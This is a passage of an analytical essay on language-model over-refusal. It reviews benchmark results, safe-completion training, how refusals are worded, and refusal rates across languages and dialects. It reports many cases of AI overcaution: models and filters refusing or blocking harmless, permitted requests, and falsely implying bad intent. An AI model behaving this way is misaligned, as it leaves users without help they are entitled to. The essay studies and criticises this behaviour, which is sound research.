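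The first three requests are clear when read as whole sentences, because only the harmless meaning makes sense. The shoplifting question is harder because, without the shopkeeper's explanation, nothing in it reveals a purpose. People often leave out their purpose because the listener can guess it, as a security trainer could if a new shop assistant asked the same question. The novelist who asks a chatbot how to paralyse someone with a knife may likewise not mention that the question is about a plot.

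Models can also ignore the words that make a request harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked for a funny picture of a well-known politician that respected the politician's rights. Llama 2 replied that it could not create content that was "disrespectful or offensive towards any individual", which implied that the user had asked for something disrespectful.

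Pan and colleagues studied such cases by recording each model's internal state at the end of a prompt and reducing it to a point on a two-dimensional map. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters. Prompts that tend to cause over-refusal formed a third, often near the border between the other two, though the maps varied with the language of the prompt. This suggests that models represent harmless questions that sound alarming somewhat differently from dangerous ones, but not always differently enough to answer them. However, a two-dimensional map discards most of the information in a model's internal state, and a prompt's position on it does not prove why the model refused.

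Misreading may not explain every case. Pattison and colleagues cite Zhao and others, who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model could therefore refuse a request that it has not classed as harmful.

### Testing for over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, the source of the Harry Potter question, in 2023 from 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. In 2024, Cui and colleagues automated the process for OR-Bench. They used a language model to write harmful prompts and turn them into harmless ones that still looked alarming, then filtered out any that remained harmful, which left 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rankings put the models in the same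 order.

Current models have almost solved XSTest but still struggle with harder tests. Jordan ran six models on several of these tests in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of supposedly harmless prompts to which each model wrote a refusal. OR-Bench-Hard is a selection of difficult prompts from OR-Bench, and FalseReject is a newer test from 2025.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
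|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

These figures do not show how often ordinary users encounter over-refusals, because researchers choose the prompts in the harder tests to provoke them. The table also leaves out blocks by the provider's filter. Claude Opus 5 wrote few refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, but a filter stopped another 17.4 per cent of the prompts. If the blocks are counted as refusals, its users would have encountered more refusals than users of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

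The link between caution and over-refusal persists in newer models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between how well models refuse harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99 per cent for safety but answered only 78 to 84 per cent of the harmless prompts. Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. On average, models refused 16 per cent of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13 per cent of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3 per cent of those about illegal activities. One possible reason is that people who study or oppose racism have to use many of the same words as racists.

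Biology shows the same pattern, with an important exception. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, asked 52 models 144 biology questions that experts had judged safe to answer and 398 that models should refuse to answer for the general public. Most of the models answered more than 98 per cent of the safe questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the best at refusing the dangerous questions, answered only 76 per cent of the safe ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 79 per cent. The safe questions they refused tended to be general ones about topics close to the dangerous ones, such as virology or biological weapons.

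Models that are strict about dangerous requests are usually strict about harmless ones too, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. When Marshall and colleagues retested it in July, a few weeks after the first run, it refused 74 per cent of the dangerous questions, up from 46 per cent, while its results on the safe ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. So a model can become much stricter about dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones.

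Developers sometimes choose to accept over-refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some legitimate scientific and security requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded a switch to the older model on about 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. A switch is gentler than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

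A model and the filters around it can separately block harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The filters would still block some harmless uses, although they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Over-refusal can also return in a model with different training. In programming tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often.

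### Rules that may not deserve obedience

All these tests define over-refusal as refusing a harmless request. Pattison and colleagues studied a different case, in which the user wants to break a rule that may not deserve obedience. They call refusing such requests regardless of whether the rule is defensible "blind refusal."

Their 1,290 cases are messages from imaginary users who want help getting round a rule. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the messages from detailed instructions. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords and families. Some cases are controls, in which the rule is fair and the model ought to refuse. The others give one of four reasons for breaking it:

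- The authority has no right to make the rule, as when a military junta imposes a curfew.
- The rule itself is indefensible, as when an employer bans red clothing for no reason.
- The authority applies the rule unfairly, as when officials fine one unlicensed street trader and ignore dozens of others on the same block.
- The rule is sound but the situation is exceptional, as when a flood washes out the only path and a hiker has to cross private farmland to get back to the car.

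Automated checks removed cases where a moderate, impartial person might defend the rule, and cases where the method of evasion, such as forgery, would give a model a separate reason to refuse. Another check flagged but did not remove cases where useful help would require dangerous knowledge, for example about weapons or hacking.

Pattison and colleagues then sent the messages to 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4 sorted the replies into help, outright refusals and deflections. A deflection, which Pattison and colleagues count as a refusal, might contain sympathy, general information or advice about legal channels, but would not enable the user to do what they had asked about. Two people checked 200 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed closely with it on this classification.

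The models gave actionable help in 24.6 per cent of 19,430 evaluations of cases with a good reason to break the rule, compared with 4.2 per cent in the control cases. This suggests that they distinguished to some extent between good and bad reasons. Dangerous knowledge explains only some of the refusals, because the models also refused in 59.6 per cent of the cases that the check had judged otherwise safe.

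More permissive models were not necessarily better at recognizing when there was a good reason to break a rule. Of the models tested, Grok 4 helped most often when there was such a reason (58 per cent), but it also helped in a third of the control cases. The versions of GPT-5.4 helped in only 8 to 11 per cent of the cases with a good reason. Pattison and colleagues judge that Claude and Gemini did best, though no model both helped often in those cases and rarely helped in the controls.

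GPT-5.4 classified more than half of the refusals as discussing whether the rule should be followed. If that is right, many models interpreted the situation correctly and still refused, so better interpretation alone would not solve the problem. But human checkers found that GPT-5.4 applied this label too readily, so the true share is probably lower.

Counting deflections as refusals also makes the models look less helpful than some users would find them. The cases could not include requests for help with a complaint or an appeal, so a reply that explained how to challenge an unfair fine would usually count as a refusal. A tenant might be better off with that reply than with a way to dodge the fine. The study shows that models rarely help people break bad rules, but it doesn't measure how often they leave people without useful advice.

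A model also cannot verify the user's account, a difficulty that Pattison and colleagues do not address. In the study, the facts given in the message make the rule unfair, but a real tenant who owes a legal fee could use the same words to describe it as illegal. If models helped whenever a user described a rule as unjust, anyone could get help by describing it that way.

How much this matters depends on the harm a false account could cause. An employee who lies about a ban on red clothing might wear a red shirt to work, but someone who lies about a quarantine order could infect other people. The objection is therefore a good reason for caution when breaking the rule could hurt someone, but a weak one for refusing most trivial requests. Human advisers face the same uncertainty and often give conditional advice, such as "If that's really what the contract says, you can ignore the clause." Models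 could do the same. A test could show whether models are cautious in the right places by varying both the plausibility of the user's story and the harm it would cause if false.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

If a model often cannot tell what a user intends, one solution is to make its decision depend less on intention. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried this with GPT-5. Its example is a technical question about remotely igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, it wrote only, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The information requested was the same both times, so at least one reply was wrong.

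OpenAI had trained o3 to sort requests into those to carry out and those to refuse. Safe-completion training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI assigns each training prompt to a category, such as privacy or illegal activity, with written rules about what a safe answer may contain.
2. A model receives the prompt together with the rules and chooses one of three responses. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline politely with a short reason and an alternative.
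3. A second model checks the answers and discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, but shows it only the original prompt, so that it learns to apply the rules without having them in front of it.
4. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

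The score in the last step is a product:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a good alternative or clearly explaining the refusal. The next table uses invented scores to apply the formula to a question about how thieves steal cars.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
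| Full instructions for stealing a particular model | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| General overview with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The formula multiplies the two values, so a dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, and a bare refusal scores little even though it is safe. The overview is the best option because it suits both a worried car owner and a researcher while giving a thief little new information. Intention still matters when a user openly states a plan to hurt someone, because OpenAI's rules then require a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

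The overview would be partial compliance if the model did not mention what it left out. GPT-5 came closer to redirection in its answer to the fireworks question. It declined to give the technical details, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Automated graders found that the safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous prompts and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful than the other version's, by a small margin for harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

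That last gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model can raise its score just by adding safety advice to each refusal. The human evaluation is more persuasive. Reviewers who did not know which model was which compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 per cent of the pairs and the other version more helpful in 30 per cent. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the other version's.

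Safe-completion training also made mistakes less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

These results do not include a simple rate of over-refusal, and later tests suggest the problem remains. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as before. Yet GPT-5 mini refused a quarter of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in Jordan's test, which labelled partial answers separately. GPT-5.4's low scores in the study by Pattison and colleagues are harder to interpret, because the study would count a reply as a deflection if it gave general guidance without a way round the rule. Training that encourages such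 replies could therefore lower a model's score.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This could make over-refusals less frustrating, but the model would still refuse the same harmless requests. Safe completion can give users part of what they wanted, but experiments with users are needed to find out whether they prefer that to an open refusal.

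### False accusations

No method eliminates over-refusals, so some people who receive a refusal will have asked for something harmless. Their number can be large even when a model rarely makes this mistake, because most requests are harmless.

In an invented example, a chatbot receives 40,000 harmless requests and 650 harmful ones. It refuses 400 of the harmless requests (1 per cent) and 600 of the harmful ones. Although it answers 99 per cent of harmless requests, 400 of its 1,000 refusals are mistakes. The table shows how many of those 400 users would also be told that their request was wrong.

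| Share of refusals that criticise the request | Harmless users refused | Harmless users criticised |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 400 |
| 62% | 400 | 248 |
| 0% | 400 | 0 |

The middle row uses the rate of criticism that Li and colleagues found with harmful prompts, which may be too high for harmless ones.

Changing the wording spares the 400 users a false accusation, though they still don't get the help they needed. For a person with a legitimate question about self-harm or racism, the accusation may be worse than the refusal. To justify that harm, the criticism would have to do some good among the other 600 users, for example by deterring them. That seems unlikely in most cases, since someone who wants to blackmail a colleague presumably knows it is wrong.

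A neutral refusal can still give a reason. "I can't tell how someone might use these details, so I'll stick to the general principles" cites the limits of what the model can know rather than the user's character. Attribution theory favours this kind of reason, although the user can still respond by offering the missing information, such as "It's for a novel."

### Asking before refusing

A model could invite that explanation by asking a question before it decides. This is plainly the right response to an incomplete request. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman et al., 2024) lists incomplete requests among five types with which a model should not simply comply. The others are unsafe requests, requests with no determinate answer, requests for something the model cannot do, and requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking what it had for lunch. Brahman and colleagues call this contextual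 non-compliance because the right response depends on what is wrong with the request. Their test also includes harmless requests that resemble the problematic ones, and the models in Jordan's study refused at most 1.3 per cent of these.

Asking a question is riskier when the chatbot is unsure of the user's purpose. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example asked all 1,000 users why they wanted the information instead of refusing. The 400 harmless users could explain themselves and get an answer one turn later. But if a quarter of the other 600 invented a convincing story, the chatbot would give 150 harmful answers. That might be acceptable for questions about shoplifting, where the answers are common knowledge, but not for questions about growing a dangerous virus.

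The question can also threaten the user's face. "Why do you want to know?" calls for a justification and implies suspicion, so an innocent user may feel accused before the model has refused anything. They may also expect a refusal whatever they say. Suggesting possible answers, as in "Is this for staff training or for a story?", would be gentler because it presumes a good reason, but it would also give a thief a ready answer.

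Developers who judge models by standard tests have little incentive to train them to ask clarifying questions. Most of these tests allow the model only one reply. Under Marshall and colleagues' scoring rules, a reply that only asked a question would count as a refusal because it would lack the requested information.

Clarifying questions work best when the answer would change what help the model gives, not just whether it helps. If a user asks how to kill a process, for example, the model can ask "Which operating system are you using?" without implying that the user has bad intentions. If the user has already said which one, or if one harmless reading is much more likely than any other, the model can answer on that assumption and let the user correct it.

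## Whether model refusals carry over between languages

Researchers have mostly studied model refusals in English, but people write to models in dozens of languages. A model that refuses well in English could fail in another language by refusing different requests, or by refusing the same ones in words that sound rude, stiff or unclear. Studies often don't separate the decision to refuse from its wording, though a model can get one right and the other wrong. For example, it might courteously refuse a question in Japanese that it would have answered in English, or make the right decision in French but express it in wording that reads like a translation.

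### Harmless requests in different languages

Pan and colleagues built MORBench, a set of 8,400 harmless prompts that look alarming, in seven languages. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each of four models refused in five of the languages. The Llama 2 models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025.

| Language | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
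| English | 61 | 36 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Japanese | 16 | 6 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Chinese | 6 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| French | 8 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Italian | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the Llama 2 models generally refused more in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. This is true of the largest model, but the smallest refused French prompts slightly more often than Chinese ones. The older models refused English prompts far more often than prompts in any other language, while the newer ones hardly ever refused English prompts and refused Japanese ones most often.

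These figures may reflect the prompts more than the languages. Pan and colleagues had a model write the prompts separately in each language, so the Japanese set is not a translation of the Italian one. The model also produced so little variety in Japanese that it needed several rounds to fill the set. If the Japanese prompts sound more alarming, even a model that is consistent across languages would refuse more of them.

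Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, a harmless task even though the posts are offensive. Spanish posts drew the most refusals (over 40 per cent from Gemma 2) and Chinese posts the fewest (0.44 per cent from GPT-4o mini). English posts drew more refusals than those in most of the other languages. But the posts in each language came from different collections, and refusal rates can vary widely between collections even within one language. Mixtral refused 4 per cent of the posts in one English collection and 33 per cent in another. The gap between Spanish and Chinese could therefore come from differences between the collections rather than between the languages.

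A low refusal rate in this task is also not always a sign of good judgement, since a model may agree to rewrite an abusive post because it failed to notice the abuse.

### The same requests in every language

Translating one set of requests removes most of this problem. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 unfinished sentences in English and Swahili, such as "A [member of some group] is known for...". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences, 104 of which involved race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

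Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the sentences are neutral. This is debatable, since a sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" invites a stereotype, and many people would decline to finish it. Whichever decision is right, GPT-5.2 did not make it consistently. Zhang and colleagues infer that English words, rather than the ideas behind them, trigger the refusals. Translation errors may also have contributed. Native speakers found that the translation software had mangled some of the group names, including the one for Sikhs, so GPT-5.2 may not have identified those groups.

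With only two models and two languages, the study can't show how common such gaps are. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 768 requests in eight languages. Three quarters of the requests were for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior, and involved no harmful or illegal means. The rest didn't shift anyone's power but touched on other things that make models cautious, such as dark fiction.

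Averaged across the models, refusal rates for the eight languages differed by at most five percentage points for any type of request. Within each model, the differences between languages were large, but averaging hides them. If one model refuses 10 per cent of requests in French and 20 per cent in Hindi, and another does the reverse, both languages average 15 per cent, even though each model treats French and Hindi users unequally.

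To measure these differences, Martorell and colleagues compared the odds of refusal in each model's most refused and least refused languages. Some gap will appear by chance, because one of the eight languages has to rank highest, so they shuffled the language labels many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. The real ratio was 1.5 to 2 times as large as the ratio expected by chance, depending on the type of request. Requests that had nothing to do with power showed the same pattern. But the ranking of languages differed from model to model. The average correlation between two models' rankings was between −0.01 and 0.13 for different kinds of pair, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

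So there is little basis for saying that AI in general refuses more in Hindi or less in German. How language affects the refusals a user sees depends on the model they use. When Martorell and colleagues gave more weight to widely used models, the refusal rate for requests to take power from someone was higher in Hindi and French than in English, but mostly because of one popular model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

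Refusals can also be so rare that differences between languages hardly matter. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent, or about 16 of 3,600, and 14 of those were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions in total, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. By contrast, *IndicSafe* (2026), which tested models in South Asian languages, reports that a small older model from Mistral refused 62 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest such rates of the models tested.

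Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) that models represent refusal in much the same way across languages. One reason for such inconsistency may be that models detect harm less reliably in some languages or, according to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), detect it but don't refuse.

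### Varieties of one language

Tests that treat Arabic or Spanish as one language can miss differences between its varieties. Arabic speakers read the news in Modern Standard Arabic, but most talk and text in a regional dialect. Many also type in Arabizi, which spells Arabic with Latin letters and numerals. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) gives refusal rates for each variety on a set of borderline prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that four small models refused. Two of them, ALLaM and Fanar, were built for Arabic speakers.

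| Model | Modern Standard | Egyptian | Levantine | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 10.8 | 31.3 | 17.1 | 45.0 |
| Fanar 9B | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 8.3 |

ALLaM refused harmless requests in Egyptian Arabic almost three times as often as the same kind of request in Modern Standard Arabic, and it refused nearly half of the harmless requests in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). Fanar's refusal rates were similar across all four varieties, so the problem is not inherent to the varieties themselves. A developer who tested ALLaM only in Modern Standard Arabic would have missed most of its over-refusals.

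*Mizan* (2026) tested how well models handle Iraqi Arabic. One model with extra safeguards blocked ordinary questions in the dialect, citing a restriction on "violative cyber content". It blocked nothing in Modern Standard Arabic, and none of the 26 other systems refused anything. The blocked replies contained no text from the model, which suggests that a filter blocked them. The most likely explanation is that the safeguard was trained on so little Iraqi Arabic that it flagged everyday words as suspicious. A user who asks what a common word means and gets a warning about cyber content can't tell that the dialect is the problem.

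### Political questions in Chinese and English

When a model refuses a question in Chinese, the cause may be the language or the company that made the model. Pan and Xu (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required companies to keep certain political content out of their models' output. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, four of them Chinese, and repeated each question in 100 conversations. They asked all but one of the models in both Chinese and English.

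The developer's country affected refusal rates more than the language of the question did. Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of Chinese prompts, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 per cent. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This is evidence against Chinese training text as the main cause, since it should have made each model refuse far more often in Chinese.

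The difference between the Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply more cautious about everything. In *PowerBench*, Martorell and colleagues used requests that avoided real places and Chinese politics, and they found no statistically clear difference in refusal rates between American and Chinese models. A developer's country therefore seems to matter most on the subjects that its government restricts.

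Pan and Xu's best hint that regulation causes the refusals is that ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and the version they tested came out before the rules took effect. But ChatGLM's academic origins could explain the difference equally well, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved causation.

Political caution can also lead a model to refuse questions that aren't political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

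### Refusals that a count can miss

To compare decisions across languages, a person or program must recognise a refusal in each language. If refusals take a different form in another language, a difference in wording can look like a difference in decision.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that English refusals began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones explained first and refused later. Many Farsi replies never stated a refusal and only suggested legal or ethical alternatives. The language model that judged the replies detected a refusal only when it came at the beginning, so it often missed even explicit refusals in the middle.

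Suppose a model declines the same 100 requests in English and Farsi, but the judge recognises 95 of the English refusals and only 60 of the Farsi ones. The model would appear to refuse about a third less often in Farsi, and the developer might respond by making it stricter. Farsi speakers would then get more over-refusals because of a measurement error.

The other multilingual studies guard against this to varying degrees. Martorell and colleagues had a second model check part of the judging, and the two judges agreed about equally well in every language. But they compared the judge with people only in English, and two models could make the same mistakes. Pan and Xu searched short replies for words such as "sorry" and "I cannot". Their method matched other evaluations more than 90 per cent of the time, but it was not designed to catch evasions. When they asked about internet censorship, one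 Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet according to law and did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites. Pan and Xu treated replies like this as inaccurate answers, not refusals, though a user may not recognise them as either.

### How models word refusals in other languages

There is very little research on whether the wording of a refusal suits the language. No one appears to have applied Li and colleagues' part-by-part coding to model refusals in Japanese, Arabic, Korean, Chinese or Spanish, or to have asked native speakers to rate such refusals. The remaining evidence comes from observations researchers made while studying something else.

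The Farsi replies, in which models refused less explicitly, are the clearest sign that models sometimes adapt their refusals to the language. The testers suggest that this comes from the training data, since Farsi speakers may find an outright refusal impolite. That is plausible, but the testers don't report how often this happened, and there might be other causes, such as weaker training on refusals in Farsi.

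Elsewhere the English formula seems to carry over into Chinese. Pan and Xu's annotators looked for phrases that typically mark a refusal in Chinese, including the equivalents of "sorry", "I am unable" and "I cannot". ChatGLM was more roundabout, saying that it was very sorry, but as an AI assistant it could provide only objective information. In the linguists' taxonomy, this is an apology followed by a statement of principle, with no direct refusal. Ernie Bot sometimes suggested changing the subject and starting a new conversation, which would count as avoidance in a person. It then erased the old conversation, which a person can't do.

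Pan and colleagues quote two French refusals of a request for a link to a network simulation containing sample malware. Llama 2 opened with "Je suis désolé" ("I'm sorry"), gave a reason and ended with "je ne peux pas" ("I can't"). A DeepSeek model gave its reason first, then refused and offered guidance. Both refusals are grammatical and use the formal "vous". These two examples show that a French refusal can follow the English pattern closely, but not how often models do this or whether French speakers mind.

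Pan and Xu found that Llama 2 sometimes answered Chinese prompts in English. They don't say how many of these replies were refusals, and no one appears to have measured how often current models refuse in the wrong language. A refusal in English would explain nothing to a user who can't read it, however well the developer had worded it.

### What instructions can change

Translation offers indirect evidence that a model can adapt its manners when someone asks it to. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American employees to their supervisors into Japanese. One email declined an invitation to a work event outside office hours. The others made a request, disagreed, apologised and expressed thanks. Each went through the model with three different prompts:

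- A simple prompt asked only for a translation.
- An audience prompt explained that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, natural tone.
- An instructional prompt added rules of Japanese business etiquette, including the advice to avoid direct refusals.

Tenzer and a Japanese coder then counted linguistic features in the emails. The English emails contained 28 phrases framed around "I", "you" or both, and no Japanese version had more than one. Even the simple prompt added apologies for the coming imposition, which the English emails lacked. The simple prompt kept the supervisors' first names and added a respectful ending to them, while the fuller prompts mostly replaced first names with surnames. Only the fuller prompts removed the common American habit of thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing.

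Fifty native speakers rated the emails' appropriateness from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.52 for the simple prompt, 5.72 for the audience prompt and 5.83 for the instructional one. Emails from both fuller prompts scored significantly higher than those from the simple one, but the difference between the fuller prompts could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from telling the model who would read the email.

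The improvement was small because the simple translations already scored well. Tenzer and colleagues also found that the level of directness hardly changed, even when the prompt recommended indirectness, but they based this on only four to six phrases in each set of five emails. Still, the raters preferred versions that were more deferential without being clearly less direct. This is encouraging but weak evidence about refusals, because only one of the five emails was a refusal and the averages combine all five. An employee's relationship with a supervisor also differs from a chatbot's relationship with a stranger.

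### One refusal in English and Japanese

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find a colleague's home address, and it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't look up your colleague's home address. If you want, I can help you write an email to her work address." The table shows this invented refusal alongside a literal Japanese translation and a more idiomatic one.

| English | Literal Japanese | Idiomatic Japanese |
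|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but" | *Sumimasen ga,* | *Mōshiwake gozaimasen ga,* |
| "I can't look up your colleague's home address." | *watashi wa anata no dōryō no jitaku no jūsho o shiraberu koto ga dekimasen.* | *dōryō no kata no go-jitaku no jūsho wa o-shirabe itashikanemasu.* |
| "If you want, I can help you write an email to her work address." | *Moshi anata ga nozomu nara, watashi wa anata ga kanojo no shokuba no adoresu ni mēru o kaku no o tetsudau koto ga dekimasu.* | *Shokuba-ate no mēru deshitara, bunmen no sakusei o o-tetsudai itashimasu.* |

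The literal version is grammatical and anyone who reads Japanese would understand it, but it sounds like a translation. The idiomatic version makes five changes.

**The apology is more formal.** Someone might say *sumimasen* after bumping into a stranger, while *mōshiwake gozaimasen* is closer to what a company would write to a customer. Either one signals to the reader that bad news is coming.

The translated emails leave out the pronouns. The literal version uses *watashi* ("I") twice, *anata* ("you") three times and *kanojo* ("her") once, but Japanese normally omits such words when the context makes them clear. *Anata* can also sound cold or presumptuous when addressed to a customer.

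**Honorifics mark who deserves respect.** *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes respectful forms for other people's actions, humble forms for the speaker's own actions towards them, and polite forms for general formality. In the idiomatic version, *no kata* and *go-* show respect for the colleague and her home, while *o-shirabe* and *itashi-* are humble forms for the chatbot's own actions. The literal version has only the general polite endings.

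Japanese refusals can use different verbs. *Dekimasen* means "cannot". *Itashikanemasu* comes from a verb meaning "to find it hard to", but Japanese businesses conventionally use it as a firm no.

The offer is shorter and more definite. It means roughly "If it is an email to her workplace, I will help with the wording." The condition makes "if you want" unnecessary, and "I will help" replaces "I can help you write".

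The decision, the order of the parts and the alternative stay the same. In both Japanese versions, the verb that expresses the refusal comes at the end of its sentence. A judge that checked only the first few words for a refusal would find only an apology.

An idiomatic refusal might also include a short reason, such as *kojin jōhō no tame* ("because it is personal information"). A vague reason is normal in a Japanese refusal, though an American might expect more detail. Some users might find the idiomatic version stiff, and we would need ratings from native speakers to know how much formality users want from a chatbot.

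### Language as a guide to culture

A developer could have a model make changes like these whenever someone writes in Japanese. This is reasonable for pronouns and basic honorifics, because they are part of the language, much as the choice between *tu* and *vous* is part of French. Anyone who writes to a stranger in Japanese has to choose some level of formality.

It is riskier to infer from the user's language how direct a refusal they would like. Someone writing in Japanese may be a Brazilian engineer in Nagoya or a teenager who finds business language funny, and someone writing in English may have grown up in Lagos or Seoul. Even native speakers of the same language refuse too differently for one rule to fit them all, as the contrast between Mexicans and Dominicans showed.

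Advice about etiquette can easily turn into generalisation. The instructional prompt used by Tenzer and colleagues included useful facts about titles and greetings, but it also described Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist". A model that applied this description literally might treat every Japanese user as unable to tolerate a direct refusal. But the Japanese speakers in Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire sometimes refused openly.

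Tenzer and colleagues propose letting users choose a style, for instance by picking "Japanese workplace" or "U.S. workplace" from a menu. They designed this for translation, but it could also work for a chatbot's own replies. With a visible setting, the model doesn't have to infer the style, and users can correct it. Most users never change their settings, though, so the developer still has to choose a sensible default.

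Copying the user's style would be another way to avoid stereotypes, but it might break a convention that the user expects the chatbot to follow. Yin and colleagues note that staff in Japanese shops almost always use honorific language, even with customers who speak casually. A Japanese user who asks a chatbot a casual question might likewise expect any refusal to be in honorific language. Cultural knowledge is useful here because it concerns the chatbot's role, not the user's personality.

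### Local indirectness and a clear refusal

The Farsi replies that offered alternatives without refusing may have been polite, but they may also have left users unsure whether the model had refused, misunderstood the question or answered as well as it could. For example, if a landlord asks in Farsi for a letter evicting a tenant without notice and receives an explanation of tenancy law, the landlord might ask again with more detail.

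People who share conventions usually recognise an indirect refusal, partly because they have a rough idea of what the other person would be reluctant to do. Chatbot users lack this kind of help. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who answers "It is possible" when asked whether a report will be ready by five. A Japanese supervisor may understand the hesitation and make other plans. If a chatbot gave the same answer, even a Japanese user might take it literally, because there is no established convention that this answer from a chatbot means "no".

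Indirect refusals could also leave some users less informed than others, even if the developer chose them out of respect for a culture. If a model says "I can't help with that part" in English but only hints at it in Farsi, English speakers learn that they need to look elsewhere, while Farsi speakers may not realize it.

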